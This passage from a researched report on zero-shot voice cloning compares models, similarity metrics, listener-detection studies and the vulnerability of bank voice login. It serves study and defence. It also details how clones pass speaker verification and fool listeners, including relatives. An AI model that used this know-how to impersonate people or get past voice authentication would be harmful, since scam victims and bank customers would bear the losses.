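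Li and colleagues are more open than PlayHT about their data. They collected it from public sources and describe turning "raw internet audio" into 200,000 hours of training speech. Their software removes segments that are too noisy, contain overlapping speakers or cut-off sentences, or seem synthetic. They don't describe checking whether the speakers gave permission. They also released the trained model, so anyone can use it.

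### Predicting sound without tokens

Replacing a sound with its closest codebook entry loses some detail, however large the codebook. JD.com's researchers found this with their own earlier token model, and in *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) they stopped using tokens. The new model still generates speech from beginning to end, but each step produces a patch of continuous values covering 80 milliseconds. A language model plans the next patch, and a small flow-matching network generates its values.

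A token model always continues from valid codebook entries, but a model without tokens uses each patch as input for the next, so small errors can build up over a long passage. To limit this, JoyAI-Voice 2.0 gives its language model two descriptions of each finished patch. One comes from a speech recogniser and keeps mainly the words, so flaws in the sound affect it relatively little. The other restores the acoustic detail that the first leaves out.

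| Model | Steps per second of speech | Three-second sample | Five-second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E | 75 | 1,800 tokens in 225 frames | 375 steps, then 7 passes for the other codebooks |
| CosyVoice 2 | 25 | 75 tokens | 125 steps, plus the flow-matching decoder |
| JoyAI-Voice 2.0 | 12.5 | about 38 patches | about 63 steps, each with its own flow matching |

The table shows how much shorter the sequences have become, which makes them easier for a language model to handle. It doesn't give relative speeds, because the steps take different amounts of computation.

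JD.com also trained the finished model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct words and for speaker similarity. In the later stages, similarity counted for five times as much. Speaker similarity, which earlier models learned as a by-product of predicting speech, has become an explicit training goal. The company used "millions of hours" of recordings and, like PlayHT, doesn't say where they came from.

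Other models from 2026 have reduced the delay further. The *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) describes a continuous model with two billion parameters that produces its first audio in 85 milliseconds, or 54 when it takes in text as it speaks. *VoiceChat-TTS* (2026) reports taking about 10 to 15 milliseconds to generate each further 80 milliseconds of speech. *X2Streaming-TTS* (2026) reports a median of 15.8 milliseconds to the first audio token for a single request and 261 milliseconds for 128 simultaneous requests, though a decoder must still turn the token into sound. In *TigerTTS* (2026), a fast draft model produces the first half-second of speech in about 15 milliseconds of computation, and the slower language model continues from there.

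These figures were measured between different start and end points, so they can't be used to rank the models. Apart from the one for 128 simultaneous requests, they are all well below the 200 to 400 milliseconds that PlayHT's users waited, most of which was network delay. The connection and the time needed to think of a reply are now bigger obstacles to using a clone in conversation than the voice model is.

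### Cloning without a transcript

A model that continues a recording usually needs a transcript of it to identify where the old text ends and the new text begins. *VoXtream2* (2026) points out that fast speech is hard to transcribe and align, so the model may start from the wrong position.

The simplest alternative is to reduce the sample to a speaker embedding, which needs no transcript. According to *Cross-Lingual F5-TTS 2* (2026), this keeps only a coarse impression of the speaker and loses detail in timbre and rhythm. Another is to train on pairs of recordings from the same person, which preserves the detail but takes much more preparation. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) lists MOSS-TTS and VoxCPM2 among the models that avoid the transcript in a third way. They keep the sample as a full sequence but mark it as separate from the speech they generate, so they can use it as a guide to the voice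 without matching it to any text.

Requiring a transcript does little to stop someone from copying a voice without permission when the clip is in a widely spoken language, because speech recognition software can transcribe it in moments. Removing the requirement matters more when the only available clip is very fast or in a language that speech recognisers handle badly.

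## How closely a few seconds of audio can be copied

Developers usually check whether a clone says the right words, how close its voice is to the reference sample, and what listeners think of it. They check the words with the word error rate (WER), counting characters instead of words in Chinese. A low rate means that one particular speech recogniser can transcribe the speech accurately, but the speech may still be poor in other ways. Le and colleagues point out that the recogniser may also mistranscribe a clone that faithfully copies an expressive or noisy recording.

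For the voice, developers compute the speaker similarity (SIM) between two speaker embeddings. Real embeddings often contain 192 numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the reference sample has the embedding (3, 4) and the clone has (4, 3), then

SIM = (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

Each 5 is the length of one list, √(3² + 4²).

Two real recordings of one person normally score well below 1, because nobody says two sentences in quite the same way. A score of 1 is therefore an unrealistic target for a clone. It is best to compare the clone's score with that of another real recording of the target speaker, scored with the same software.

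Developers also ask people to rate clips from 1 to 5, once for sound quality and once for similarity to the reference sample. These ratings are hard to compare across studies because listeners judge a clip partly by the other clips they hear in the same session.

### Original or re-synthesised?

SIM has two versions. SIM-o compares the clone with the original sample, while SIM-r compares it with a copy of the sample that has passed through the model's own codec or vocoder. That copy has some of the same distortions as the clone, so SIM-r tends to be higher.

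Le and colleagues reported both scores for VALL-E and Voicebox in a test where each model continued a recording after its first three seconds. VALL-E scored 0.508 on SIM-r and 0.452 on SIM-o, which compares the clone with the real recording. Voicebox scored 0.616 and 0.593, a drop less than half as large. SIM-o is therefore the better measure of how closely a clone resembles a person, and most later papers report it.

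Converting spectrograms back into sound can lower SIM-o even without any cloning. In *CtrlSpeech* (2026), real English recordings scored 0.73 against other recordings of the same speakers, but 0.69 after a vocoder rebuilt them from their spectrograms.

### Voicebox's results in 2023

For their main test, Le and colleagues used 4- to 10-second recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. They gave each model the text of a recording and a three-second clip of the same reader saying something else. For the listening test, they collected ten ratings for each of 50 clips per system.

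| System | WER | SIM-o | SIM-r | Quality rating | Similarity rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 2.2% | 0.754 | – | 3.98 | 4.01 |
| Voicebox | 1.9% | 0.662 | 0.681 | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| VALL-E | 5.9% | – | 0.580 | – | – |
| YourTTS | 7.7% | 0.337 | – | 3.27 | 3.19 |
| A3T | 63.3% | 0.046 | 0.146 | – | – |

YourTTS, an earlier cloning model, reduces the sample to a speaker embedding. A3T, an earlier infilling model trained on studio recordings of about 100 people, hardly imitated new speakers. Listeners did not rate VALL-E because Microsoft had not made it available.

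The recogniser made fewer errors on Voicebox's speech than on the real recordings. This probably means that Voicebox's pronunciation was more regular, which helps a recogniser, not that people would find it clearer. Voicebox scored well above the older systems on similarity but below a real recording. Listeners noticed the difference too, and the gap of 0.30 in their similarity ratings is larger than the margins of error, which were about 0.1 on each side. The gap of 0.20 in quality ratings is less certain.

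This was also a favourable test, because Le and colleagues had trained Voicebox on audiobooks and LibriSpeech consists of audiobooks, though the test readers were not in the training data.

### Two seconds, three seconds or ten

Meta advertised that Voicebox could match a sample "as short as two seconds long", although the main test used three seconds. When Le and colleagues tried other lengths, speaker similarity (SIM-r) rose quickly as the sample grew, then stayed level up to ten seconds. The word error rate fell slightly with longer samples.

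Meta reports that Voicebox matched VALL-E's speaker similarity with roughly two-thirds as much audio. VALL-E had three seconds, so Voicebox needed about two to reach the same SIM-r score of 0.58. With three seconds, Voicebox scored 0.681. Meta's claim was therefore true, but a two-second sample gave a noticeably looser copy than the three-second sample used for the published results.

Three seconds of audio gave Voicebox most of the similarity it could reach, so people who would rather not be cloned would gain little protection by posting three-second clips instead of ten-second ones. A longer recording may still improve a clone in ways that a speaker embedding hardly captures, such as how the person pauses or laughs.

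### Speaking a language the speaker never used

Le and colleagues tested the multilingual version of Voicebox with three-second samples in six languages and text in the same six, which makes 36 combinations. The average SIM-o was 0.48. It was 0.61 when the sample and the text were in the same language and 0.45 when they were not. The lowest score, 0.385, came from English samples with Portuguese text.

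Human listeners heard almost no such loss when they rated English speech that Voicebox had generated from samples in each language. Clones of Portuguese speakers got 3.96 for similarity and clones of English speakers got 3.93, although their SIM-o scores were 0.426 and 0.535 respectively. Either the embedding treats a change of language as partly a change of speaker, or people find it hard to compare voices across languages and rate the clone generously. The test can't distinguish these explanations, but in both cases SIM underestimates how convincing a cross-language clone will be to a listener.

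Longer samples improved the voice match in these tests but often made the words less accurate, especially when the model used an English speaker's voice for another language. Le and colleagues suspect that the model, trained mostly on English, increasingly treated the whole text as English and mispronounced it.

Voicebox was trained mostly on English, but its same-language score was lowest for English, at 0.535, and highest for Polish, at 0.641. Real English recordings also scored lower than real Polish ones, however, at 0.636 against 0.743. In every language, Voicebox scored between 0.09 and 0.12 below real recordings. Polish and Portuguese are not rare languages, so this result can't be extended to languages with almost no recorded speech.

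### What PlayHT published

When PlayHT launched PlayHT 2.0, it claimed that the model could copy a voice with "stunning accuracy and resemblance" from three seconds of audio, and could clone voices in "almost any language or accent". The launch announcement includes some sample clips but no similarity scores, error rates or listener ratings, and it describes no test.

On a product page for PlayAI 2.0 Conversational, which the company released under its new name, PlayAI claims that "97% of the time it's impossible to tell it's an AI speaking". It doesn't explain how it arrived at this figure, which can't be assessed without knowing how many people listened, what they heard and whether any of the clips were real. The claim is also about whether speech sounds human, and a voice can sound human without resembling the target speaker. On the same page, the company promises a "perfect replica" from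 30 seconds of audio, ten times the length given in the launch announcement for PlayHT 2.0.

The company was more open about a later model, Dialog. PlayAI (2025) reported a test by Podonos, an outside evaluation firm, in which 100 people compared 60 clips from Dialog with ElevenLabs' versions of the same text. They preferred Dialog 76% of the time, and PlayAI said it was releasing the raw data. This is much better evidence than the 97% claim, but the test measured which speech people preferred, not how closely either system copied a voice. Dialog officially supported nine languages, and PlayAI described another 23 as experimental, which suggests that the earlier claim of "almost any language" was overstated.

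### Scores in 2026

Developers now mostly use a test set that ByteDance published with its Seed-TTS model in 2024. According to *WavTTS* (2026), it has 1,088 English samples from Common Voice, for which volunteers record themselves reading sentences, and 2,020 Chinese samples from the DiDiSpeech collection. Du and colleagues also describe about 400 hard cases with tongue twisters and repeated words. Each model receives a sample of about three seconds.

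Published scores for the same system often conflict. For F5-TTS in English, Li and colleagues list a SIM of 0.647, while *DiTAR* (2025) gives 0.67. Zadorozhnyy and colleagues ran the model again in 2026 and got 0.664, which supports the higher figure. The two scores for Seed-TTS, 0.762 and 0.790, belong to different versions of the model, and the higher one comes from a version that uses diffusion.

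Li and colleagues report oddly high scores for their own model, PilotTTS: 0.815 in English and 0.862 in Chinese, far above every other model's. They don't name the embedding model they used, and they list these scores alongside ones that other developers published. In a separate comparison in the same paper, on other voices, PilotTTS scored 0.810 and CosyVoice 3 scored 0.796. That lead of 0.014 is much smaller than PilotTTS's lead of 0.082 over CosyVoice 3 in the main Chinese comparison. Li and colleagues most likely measured PilotTTS on a different scale from the other models, so the table below leaves it out.

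The scores for real recordings come from *CosyVoice 3* and the rest from *JoyAI-Voice 2.0*, converted to the usual scale. All the SIM scores use a speaker verification model based on Microsoft's WavLM network.

| System | Year | English WER | English SIM | Chinese character errors | Chinese SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | – | 2.14% | 0.734 | 1.26% | 0.755 |
| Seed-TTS | 2024 | 2.25% | 0.762 | 1.12% | 0.796 |
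| F5-TTS | 2024 | 2.00% | 0.670 | 1.53% | 0.760 |
| CosyVoice 3 | 2025 | 2.21% | 0.720 | 1.12% | 0.781 |
| Qwen3-TTS | 2026 | 1.23% | 0.717 | 1.22% | 0.770 |
| dots.tts | 2026 | 1.30% | 0.771 | 0.94% | 0.810 |
| FireRedTTS3 | 2026 | 1.64% | 0.772 | 1.01% | 0.809 |
| JoyAI-Voice 2.0 | 2026 | 1.27% | 0.739 | 0.74% | 0.771 |

English word errors have fallen by almost half since 2024, but similarity has improved less. The diffusion version of Seed-TTS has a similarity score of 0.790, still higher than any English one in the table.

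Small differences between the leading models mean little. Three papers report error rates of 2.14%, 2.06% and 1.90% for the same real English recordings, a wider spread than the gap between the three best models. A model's design alone doesn't predict its score either. DiTAR's developers reported 0.735 in English, but *CtrlSpeech* reports 0.59 for a version its researchers rebuilt with different training data.

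### Closer to the speaker than the speaker?

Several models in the table score higher than the real recordings, which, taken literally, would mean that their clones sound more like the speaker than the speaker's own recordings do.

A better explanation is that SIM also depends on the recording. The clone copies the sample's microphone, room and mood along with the voice, while another recording of the same person may differ in all three. Such effects can be large. In the Voicebox paper's noise-removal test, real speech scored 0.687 when clean and 0.287 with noise added, although the speaker was the same. A clone can therefore score higher than a real recording because it matches one particular clip more closely, even if it isn't a better likeness of the person.

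In *CtrlSpeech*, listeners rated real English recordings 3.85 for similarity and the larger of the two cloning models 3.78, so they heard very little difference. The SIM-o scores were 0.73 for the recordings and 0.63 for the model. In the Voicebox test, a SIM-o gap of about the same size went with a difference of 0.30 rating points, compared with 0.07 here, so SIM-o gaps can't be converted into rating gaps at a fixed rate.

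People do not necessarily prefer the closest copy. *ImageTTS* (2026) describes a speech model built from an image generator and compares it with other systems using a single procedure. The model got the best listener ratings, 4.08 in English and 4.01 in Chinese, but the paper reports that speaker similarity is the model's main weakness.

### Why similarity scores disagree

A speaker similarity (SIM) score can't be interpreted without knowing which embedding model was used to compute it. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) scored the same clips with three embedding models. The smaller version of Qwen3-TTS scored 0.678, 0.936 and 0.840.

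If one scale were simply more generous than another, researchers could still use either to rank systems. But the order changes too:

| System | ECAPA-TDNN | WavLM | Resemblyzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndexTTS2 | 0.695 | 0.885 | 0.854 |
| Qwen3-TTS, smaller version | 0.678 | 0.936 | 0.840 |
| XTTS-v2 | 0.575 | 0.923 | 0.816 |

IndexTTS2 scores highest of the three with ECAPA-TDNN and lowest with WavLM. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports frequent disagreements of this kind on the Seed-TTS test set. Scores labelled "WavLM" aren't always comparable with each other either. The larger Qwen3-TTS scored 0.938 in this test and 0.717 on the English Seed-TTS set, with different recordings and a different version of WavLM.

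Mikheev and colleagues think some of the lower scores arose because Qwen3-TTS and IndexTTS2 turn each sample into a clean, studio-like voice, which is easy to understand but further from the speaker's. Their own model keeps the quirks of the recording and came first on all three scales, but its word error rate was 5.8%, compared with 0.8% for the smaller Qwen3-TTS. They didn't measure the cleaning directly, and their samples were studio recordings that needed little of it. If the effect is real, it helps anyone who wants a clean clone but has only a poor recording of their target.

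Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, question the usual way of measuring voice similarity automatically. Developers usually pick an embedding model with a low equal error rate in speaker verification. This is the error rate at the setting where the software wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. They assume that a model which rarely confuses speakers will also rate similarity as people do.

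To test this, Chen and colleagues trained embedding models in 35 different ways and compared their scores with human ratings of 16,905 pairs of recordings, each pair from two different speakers. The rank correlation between a model's equal error rate and its agreement with the listeners was +0.07, practically zero. The training method mattered far more. Models trained with common methods, which teach them to sort recordings by speaker, agreed poorly with the listeners, with correlations of 0.08 to 0.30. Models trained to compare a recording with the average of the same speaker's other recordings reached 0.40 to 0.50.

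They trace the difference to how many independent directions a model uses to tell speakers apart. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the amounts by which speakers vary along each direction, the effective number of directions is

*d* = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Three directions with equal variation give *d* = 3. With variations of 4, 1 and 1, *d* is 36/18 = 2, because most of the variation is in one direction. Models that used more directions agreed less with people (rank correlation −0.95). People seem to judge voices on a few broad qualities, while verification software benefits from detecting many small ones. When Chen and colleagues limited one model to three numbers per voice, its agreement with listeners rose from 0.08 to 0.74, but it became bad at telling speakers apart.

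This makes it hard to read a rise in SIM from 0.72 to 0.77 as an audible improvement, though the score still separates a failed clone, such as A3T's, from a good one. Chen and colleagues also used real recordings of different people, so the same correlations may not hold for a clone and its target, which are meant to sound like one person. Whether SIM matches what people hear matters more now that developers such as JD.com train their models to raise it, because a model could learn to raise its score without sounding any closer to the target to listeners.

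Replacing the embedding with an AI judge doesn't solve this yet. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* reports that speech-language models agreed with trained raters best on pronunciation and worst on open-ended questions, such as whether a voice kept a consistent identity.

### Voices that models copy less well

An average over a thousand speakers can hide large differences between them. In *No-Shot Text-to-Speech*, Francis, Netzorg and colleagues (2026) tested six cloning models on speakers who identify as transgender or otherwise not cisgender, and on a comparison group of mostly cisgender speakers. Sixteen listeners rated each clone's similarity to the real voice on a scale from 0 to 100.

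| Model | Transgender and other non-cisgender speakers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | 74.7 | 67.8 |
| E2 TTS | 72.1 | 65.2 |
| CosyVoice 2 | 62.6 | 56.1 |
| Zonos | 46.8 | 50.1 |
| XTTS | 42.9 | 55.0 |
| LinaSpeech | 39.9 | 58.9 |

Models vary in how well they copy these speakers. Three did better with them, by about 7 points, but two did clearly worse, by 12 and 19 points. The difference for Zonos could be chance. Francis and colleagues suggest that training data is the reason for the variation. XTTS and LinaSpeech were trained on recordings of people reading aloud, while F5-TTS and E2 TTS were trained on spontaneous speech, which is more varied.

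The listening test covered only four speakers from each group, so one unusual voice could shift an average by several points. The recordings of the two groups also came from different collections. The results are good evidence that models differ in whose voices they copy well, but weaker evidence about transgender speakers in general.

The same study shows that SIM can miss a failure. Listeners rated XTTS 12 points lower for non-cisgender speakers than for cisgender speakers, but the three embedding models gave the two groups almost identical scores, and any difference slightly favored the non-cisgender speakers. The English part of the Seed-TTS set would also be unlikely to reveal such a problem, because its samples come from Common Voice, which has almost no transgender participants.

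Le and colleagues warned that Voicebox would work less well for accents that were rare in its training data, but did not measure by how much. A single SIM score can't show this, since a clone may have the right timbre and the wrong accent. In *MimicLM*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore score speaker identity, accent and emotion separately.

Li and colleagues trained PilotTTS further on about 16,000 hours of speech in 14 Chinese dialects and had listeners judge its pronunciation. A clip failed if more than 10% of it was mispronounced. The model succeeded 91.8% of the time when the sample was in the same dialect as the new speech, and 86.5% when the sample was in standard Mandarin. It can thus make people appear to speak a dialect that they didn't use in the sample and perhaps don't speak at all. The success rates cover only pronunciation, not whether the voice was still recognisable.

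Changing the emotion of a cloned voice usually makes it sound less like the original speaker. In another test by Li and colleagues, asking for a particular emotion lowered the similarity score of PilotTTS from 0.810 to 0.733 and that of IndexTTS from 0.768 to 0.423. Part of the drop is expected, since a real person's angry voice also differs from their calm one.

The standard test sets consist of audiobooks and sentences read aloud, and the published averages don't report results separately for children's voices or phone recordings. A high score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model can copy a voice from a voicemail greeting.

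More varied training data would probably reduce some of these gaps, but collecting it also raises a consent problem. Francis and colleagues found only one set of recordings suitable for their test, and it had 14 speakers. A larger public set would help developers build better voices for transgender people who rely on speech devices. But anyone could also use the labelled recordings to clone or identify members of a group that already faces harassment. Francis and colleagues argue that transgender and queer people should help design such collections, with strict limits on who can use the recordings.

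## Whether listeners and voice-recognition systems are fooled

A voice clone may sound like a particular person but not sound human, or the reverse. On a phone call, the likeness usually matters more, since few people who hear a relative's voice wonder whether it is a machine's. But most experiments have tested whether clones sound human.

### Does it sound like the same person?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) tested both listeners and voice-recognition systems in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They used ElevenLabs' instant cloning tool to clone the voices of 220 people living in the US from two short recordings of each. Then 304 listeners, who weren't told that some of the voices were synthetic, heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking.

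When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. To check whether listeners would say "same" to almost anything, Barrington and colleagues also paired real people with similar voices, using speaker embeddings to find each speaker's closest match in the collection. The median listener called only 11% of these pairs the same. The clones were much more convincing than a real person with a similar voice, but less convincing than a real recording of the speaker. When both clips were real recordings of one speaker, 59% of listeners answered "same" every time, compared with 27% when one clip was a clone.

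Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, ran a larger test with 1,290 listeners. They used recordings of 100 American public figures and clones made with Sonic 3, a commercial system from Cartesia. When a pair had two different speakers, both were of the same gender, age bracket and broad accent group. The table shows how often listeners answered "same".

| Pair | Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Tang and Groh (all answers) |
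|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one speaker | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of the same speaker | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different speakers | 11% | 26% |

Tang and Groh's listeners answered "same" less often for clones, but also for real recordings. This is probably because the clips came from separate interviews and podcasts, in which a person's microphone and mood vary, while Barrington and colleagues' speakers all used the same web application. Tang and Groh's listeners answered "same" 91% of the time when both clips came from one recording. That rate fell by 22 percentage points when the second clip came from a different recording of the same person, and by only 10 more when the second clip was a clone.

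A wrong accent can reveal that a voice is cloned. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites experiments with cloned voices in which a difference in accent biased listeners' judgments of whether two clips came from the same person. This should help speakers whose accents the models reproduce badly.

### Does it sound human?

Another 300 people in Barrington and colleagues' study heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated. Half the clips were clones. Listeners labelled 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones correctly, where guessing would give 50%. A fifth of the listeners did no better than chance on the clones.

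Listeners were more accurate with longer clips and with spontaneous speech. The spontaneous clips also tended to be longer, so Barrington and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with 25 new clips and 30 new listeners. Accuracy again rose with length, but neither effect was statistically significant when they analysed both together. They suggest that people who suspect a caller should ask open-ended questions to keep the conversation going. This is sensible, but their clips averaged only five seconds, so they didn't test how accurate listeners would be after several minutes of talk. Longer clips also made listeners in the identity test more likely to answer "same".

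Older systems were easier to detect. Nautilus reported in 2023 that synthetic speech fooled 529 English and Mandarin speakers about 27% of the time in an experiment by Kimberly Mai of University College London and colleagues. Barrington and colleagues' clones fooled listeners 39% of the time. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since Mai and colleagues used only one speaker per language.

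Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners judged clones to be human almost as often as real voices. They used the same ElevenLabs tool to clone 40 voices from about four minutes of speech each. Their 50 listeners called 58% of the clones human, compared with 62% of the real voices. A second experiment added generic ElevenLabs voices that didn't imitate a particular person. A new group of listeners called 70% of the clones, 72% of the real voices and only 39% of the generic voices human.

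The largest test is in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026). In an online game, 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments about real speech and the output of 138 systems, not all of which clone voices. A useful way to compare these studies is by the gap between how often listeners called real speech human and how often they called synthetic speech human. The gap is zero for someone who can't hear any difference.

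| Study | Synthetic voices | Synthetic speech called human | Real speech called human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Clones from two short recordings | 39% | 67% | 28 points |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test | Clones from four minutes | 58% | 62% | 4 points |
| Lavan and colleagues, second test | The same clones | 70% | 72% | 2 points |
| Lavan and colleagues, second test | Generic voices | 39% | 72% | 33 points |
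| Müller and Choong | 138 systems | 29% | 64% | 35 points |

The longer samples may explain part of the difference between the two ElevenLabs studies, but the recordings differed too. In Barrington and colleagues' test, the six recordings that every listener labelled correctly were all real, and contained background noise, mouth clicks and "um"s. Lavan and colleagues' listeners had no such clues, because the researchers removed breaths, hesitations and background noise from all their clips, real and synthetic. They also regenerated any clones with obvious flaws. Their result therefore applies better to polished messages, for which a forger can also discard bad attempts, than to spontaneous conversation.

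Müller and Choong compared their results with those of a similar game from 2021. Players caught 71.2% of fakes, close to the earlier 72.9%, but their accuracy on real recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of genuine speech. Some of their real clips came from collections that didn't exist in 2021, so the recordings may explain part of the fall. Still, Lavan and colleagues saw a similar effect within a single study. Listeners called 81% of the real voices human when the alternatives were generic AI voices, but only 62% of the same recordings when the alternatives were clones.

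Players of the 2026 game caught 61.3% of fakes from commercial services, 65.9% from token-based language models and 76.8% from flow-matching models. On these figures, fakes from PlayHT 2.0's family of models are harder to spot than those from Voicebox's. But the groups mix older and newer models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

In a small experiment, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026, *Can You Tell It's AI?*) had two of PlayHT's stock voices and two American speakers read the same four scam scripts, once calmly and once urgently. The 22 listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Most of them took six of the eight synthetic clips for human and five of the eight human clips for synthetic. With just two human readers, the result depends heavily on how natural those two happened to sound. The experiment also didn't test how well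 PlayHT copies a voice, because the stock voices weren't meant to imitate anyone the listeners could compare them with.

Microsoft has published a much larger test in far less detail. Its product page, *MAI Voice 2.1*, describes a model that can copy a voice from a five-second sample. In what the company calls a Turing test with 4,000 listeners, 50.3% rated the model at least as human-like as human recordings. Microsoft labels the test as internal and combines the results of two versions of the model. It doesn't say whether the voices were clones or stock voices, so the figure is evidence about how human the speech sounds but not about cloning.

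The 50.3% score doesn't mean that listeners were guessing, because ties count in the model's favour. If a fifth of listeners had heard no difference and the rest had split evenly, the score would have been 60%. Unless the test ruled out ties, a model that people couldn't distinguish from a human should score above 50%.

Training helps listeners only a little. Mai and colleagues played examples of fake speech to some participants beforehand, which improved their detection by less than 4%, according to Nautilus. Müller and Choong told players the right answer after every clip. Accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among players who had completed more than 15, and it stopped improving after about 20. Some of that gain may have come from weaker players giving up. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how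 listeners' brains responded to synthetic voices without making their answers more accurate.

### Familiar voices, phone lines and pressure

Most of these listeners heard strangers, but a caller who imitates a relative has to convince someone who knows the voice. *Hello, It's Me* (2021) found that the better listeners knew the speaker, the more sceptical they were of a fake.

*Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021) describes a test with a professor's cloned voice. Listeners caught the fake 37% of the time on average, and the rate ranged from 27% to 63% across groups. The researchers suggest that one group of students did well partly because they knew the professor's voice. A later review in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) presents the 37% as a result for people familiar with the voice. This is misleading because about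 two-thirds of the largest group didn't know the voice.

Knowing the speaker still gives listeners an advantage with newer cloning models. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) gave an animated character a zero-shot clone of an online content creator's voice. Participants, who followed the creator, often commented that they recognised the voice, but they also pointed out how it differed from the real one. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, researchers cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. These participants found the clones of themselves and their friends no more trustworthy than the real recordings, and sometimes less so, whereas strangers tended to rate the clones higher.

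Impersonating a victim's daughter is therefore harder than impersonating a bank employee whom the victim has never met. How much harder is unknown, because none of these studies measured how often people accept a clone of a friend's voice on a real call.

A phone line removes some of the detail in a voice. According to *A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices*, filtering generally makes familiar voices harder to recognise, while longer recordings make famous voices easier to recognise. A poor line could hide a clone's flaws, but it could also make the clone sound less like the target speaker. These findings don't show which effect is stronger.

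Participants who must label voices as real or synthetic know that some are fake, a warning that people answering the phone normally don't get. In their identity test, Barrington and colleagues didn't mention AI to the listeners, but those listeners were still concentrating on the voices. The researchers expect people who are paying less attention to be easier to fool. Stress is harder to reproduce in an experiment. Bhatti and colleagues varied how urgent the speaker sounded, but their listeners had no money or relative at risk.

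Some experiments have tested live conversation, though not with clones of people the listener knows. Bhatti and colleagues cite experiments in which ViKing, an automated calling system, persuaded a substantial share of participants to reveal sensitive information. They also cite research in which people complied with scam calls despite voicing suspicion. Noticing that a voice sounds odd may therefore not be enough to protect someone. In Nautilus, Mai advises people to consider what the caller wants, and to verify the source and talk to others before transferring a large sum.

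### How voice login compares speakers

Some banks let customers verify their identity by voice. When a customer enrols, speaker verification software converts a recording of their voice into an embedding. On a later call, it computes a new embedding and accepts the caller if the cosine similarity between the two reaches a threshold that the bank or its supplier chooses. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine customers, because their voices vary from day to day.

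Developers score their clones with the same calculation, SIM, so a cloning model that improves its score is in effect getting better at passing this kind of login. It may still fail, because the bank's embedding model may differ from the developer's. But a developer that rewards its model for higher similarity, as JD.com does, is training it on a test much like the bank's.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, tested a voice-verification model with clones of 50 Mandarin speakers made with three freely available tools. They set the model's threshold so that it would accept only one stranger in 10,000, but it accepted between 43% and 83% of the clones, depending on the tool. The threshold gave little protection because it was based on strangers speaking in their own voices. The clones' average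 similarity was between 0.56 and 0.68, and Hong and colleagues give 0.6 to 0.8 as typical for two genuine recordings of one person. Because these ranges overlap so much, a threshold high enough to stop most of the clones would also lock out many customers.

Hong and colleagues trained each tool on 20 minutes of the target speaker's voice, so the clones weren't zero-shot, and the figures don't show how often a clone made from a three-second sample would succeed. Their abstract refers to commercial verification systems, but the model they describe is a published design that they trained themselves on public recordings.

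King writes that verification systems can be highly vulnerable to generated speech and so must include a countermeasure, in practice a synthetic speech detector. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) describes a login system with such a detector built in. On a public test set, it missed 3.6% of fakes when set to wrongly flag the same share of real speech, a figure known as the equal error rate. At that setting, a call centre with 100,000 genuine calls a day would wrongly flag 3,600 of them. The equal error rate ranged from under 1% to nearly 8% depending on the method of attack. Heavy audio compression mattered less, raising it to about 4.5%. Unfamiliar cloning systems can be a bigger problem. They raised the error rate of a detector that Hong and colleagues tested from under 1% to about 25%.

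Verification software's results don't always match people's judgments about who is speaking. Tang and Groh compared listeners' answers with the similarity scores of eleven speech models. For all eleven, a high score was a less reliable sign that listeners would hear the same person when one of the clips was synthetic than when both were real. They point out that a bank's software would probably accept some clones that a human would recognise as someone else, and suggest catching these with a model trained on listeners' judgments. That model would need to be more accurate than the listeners in their study, who heard two genuine recordings of one person as different people 31% of the time and accepted clones as the real person 59% of the time. If it copied those judgments exactly, it would turn away almost a third of genuine customers and let in most of the clones.

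### What standards bodies and banks advise

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has ruled out voice login for the online government services that its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) cover. The detailed rules, in *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, state: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." Services may use other biometrics, such as fingerprints and faces, only with a physical device the user has, and must always offer a non-biometric alternative.

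The same rules require any biometric system to accept no more than one stranger in 10,000, assuming the stranger doesn't try to imitate the user. Hong and colleagues set their model to the same rate, and it still accepted a large share of the clones. Meeting such an accuracy requirement therefore doesn't show that a system can resist cloning. NIST's guidelines don't bind private banks, which can continue to offer voice login.

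Two of Hong's co-authors work for WeBank, a Chinese online bank. Their paper, which is not a statement of the bank's policy, also warns that voice authentication alone is unlikely to be reliable. It recommends multi-factor authentication, which requires at least one further proof of identity, such as a one-time code or a registered device.

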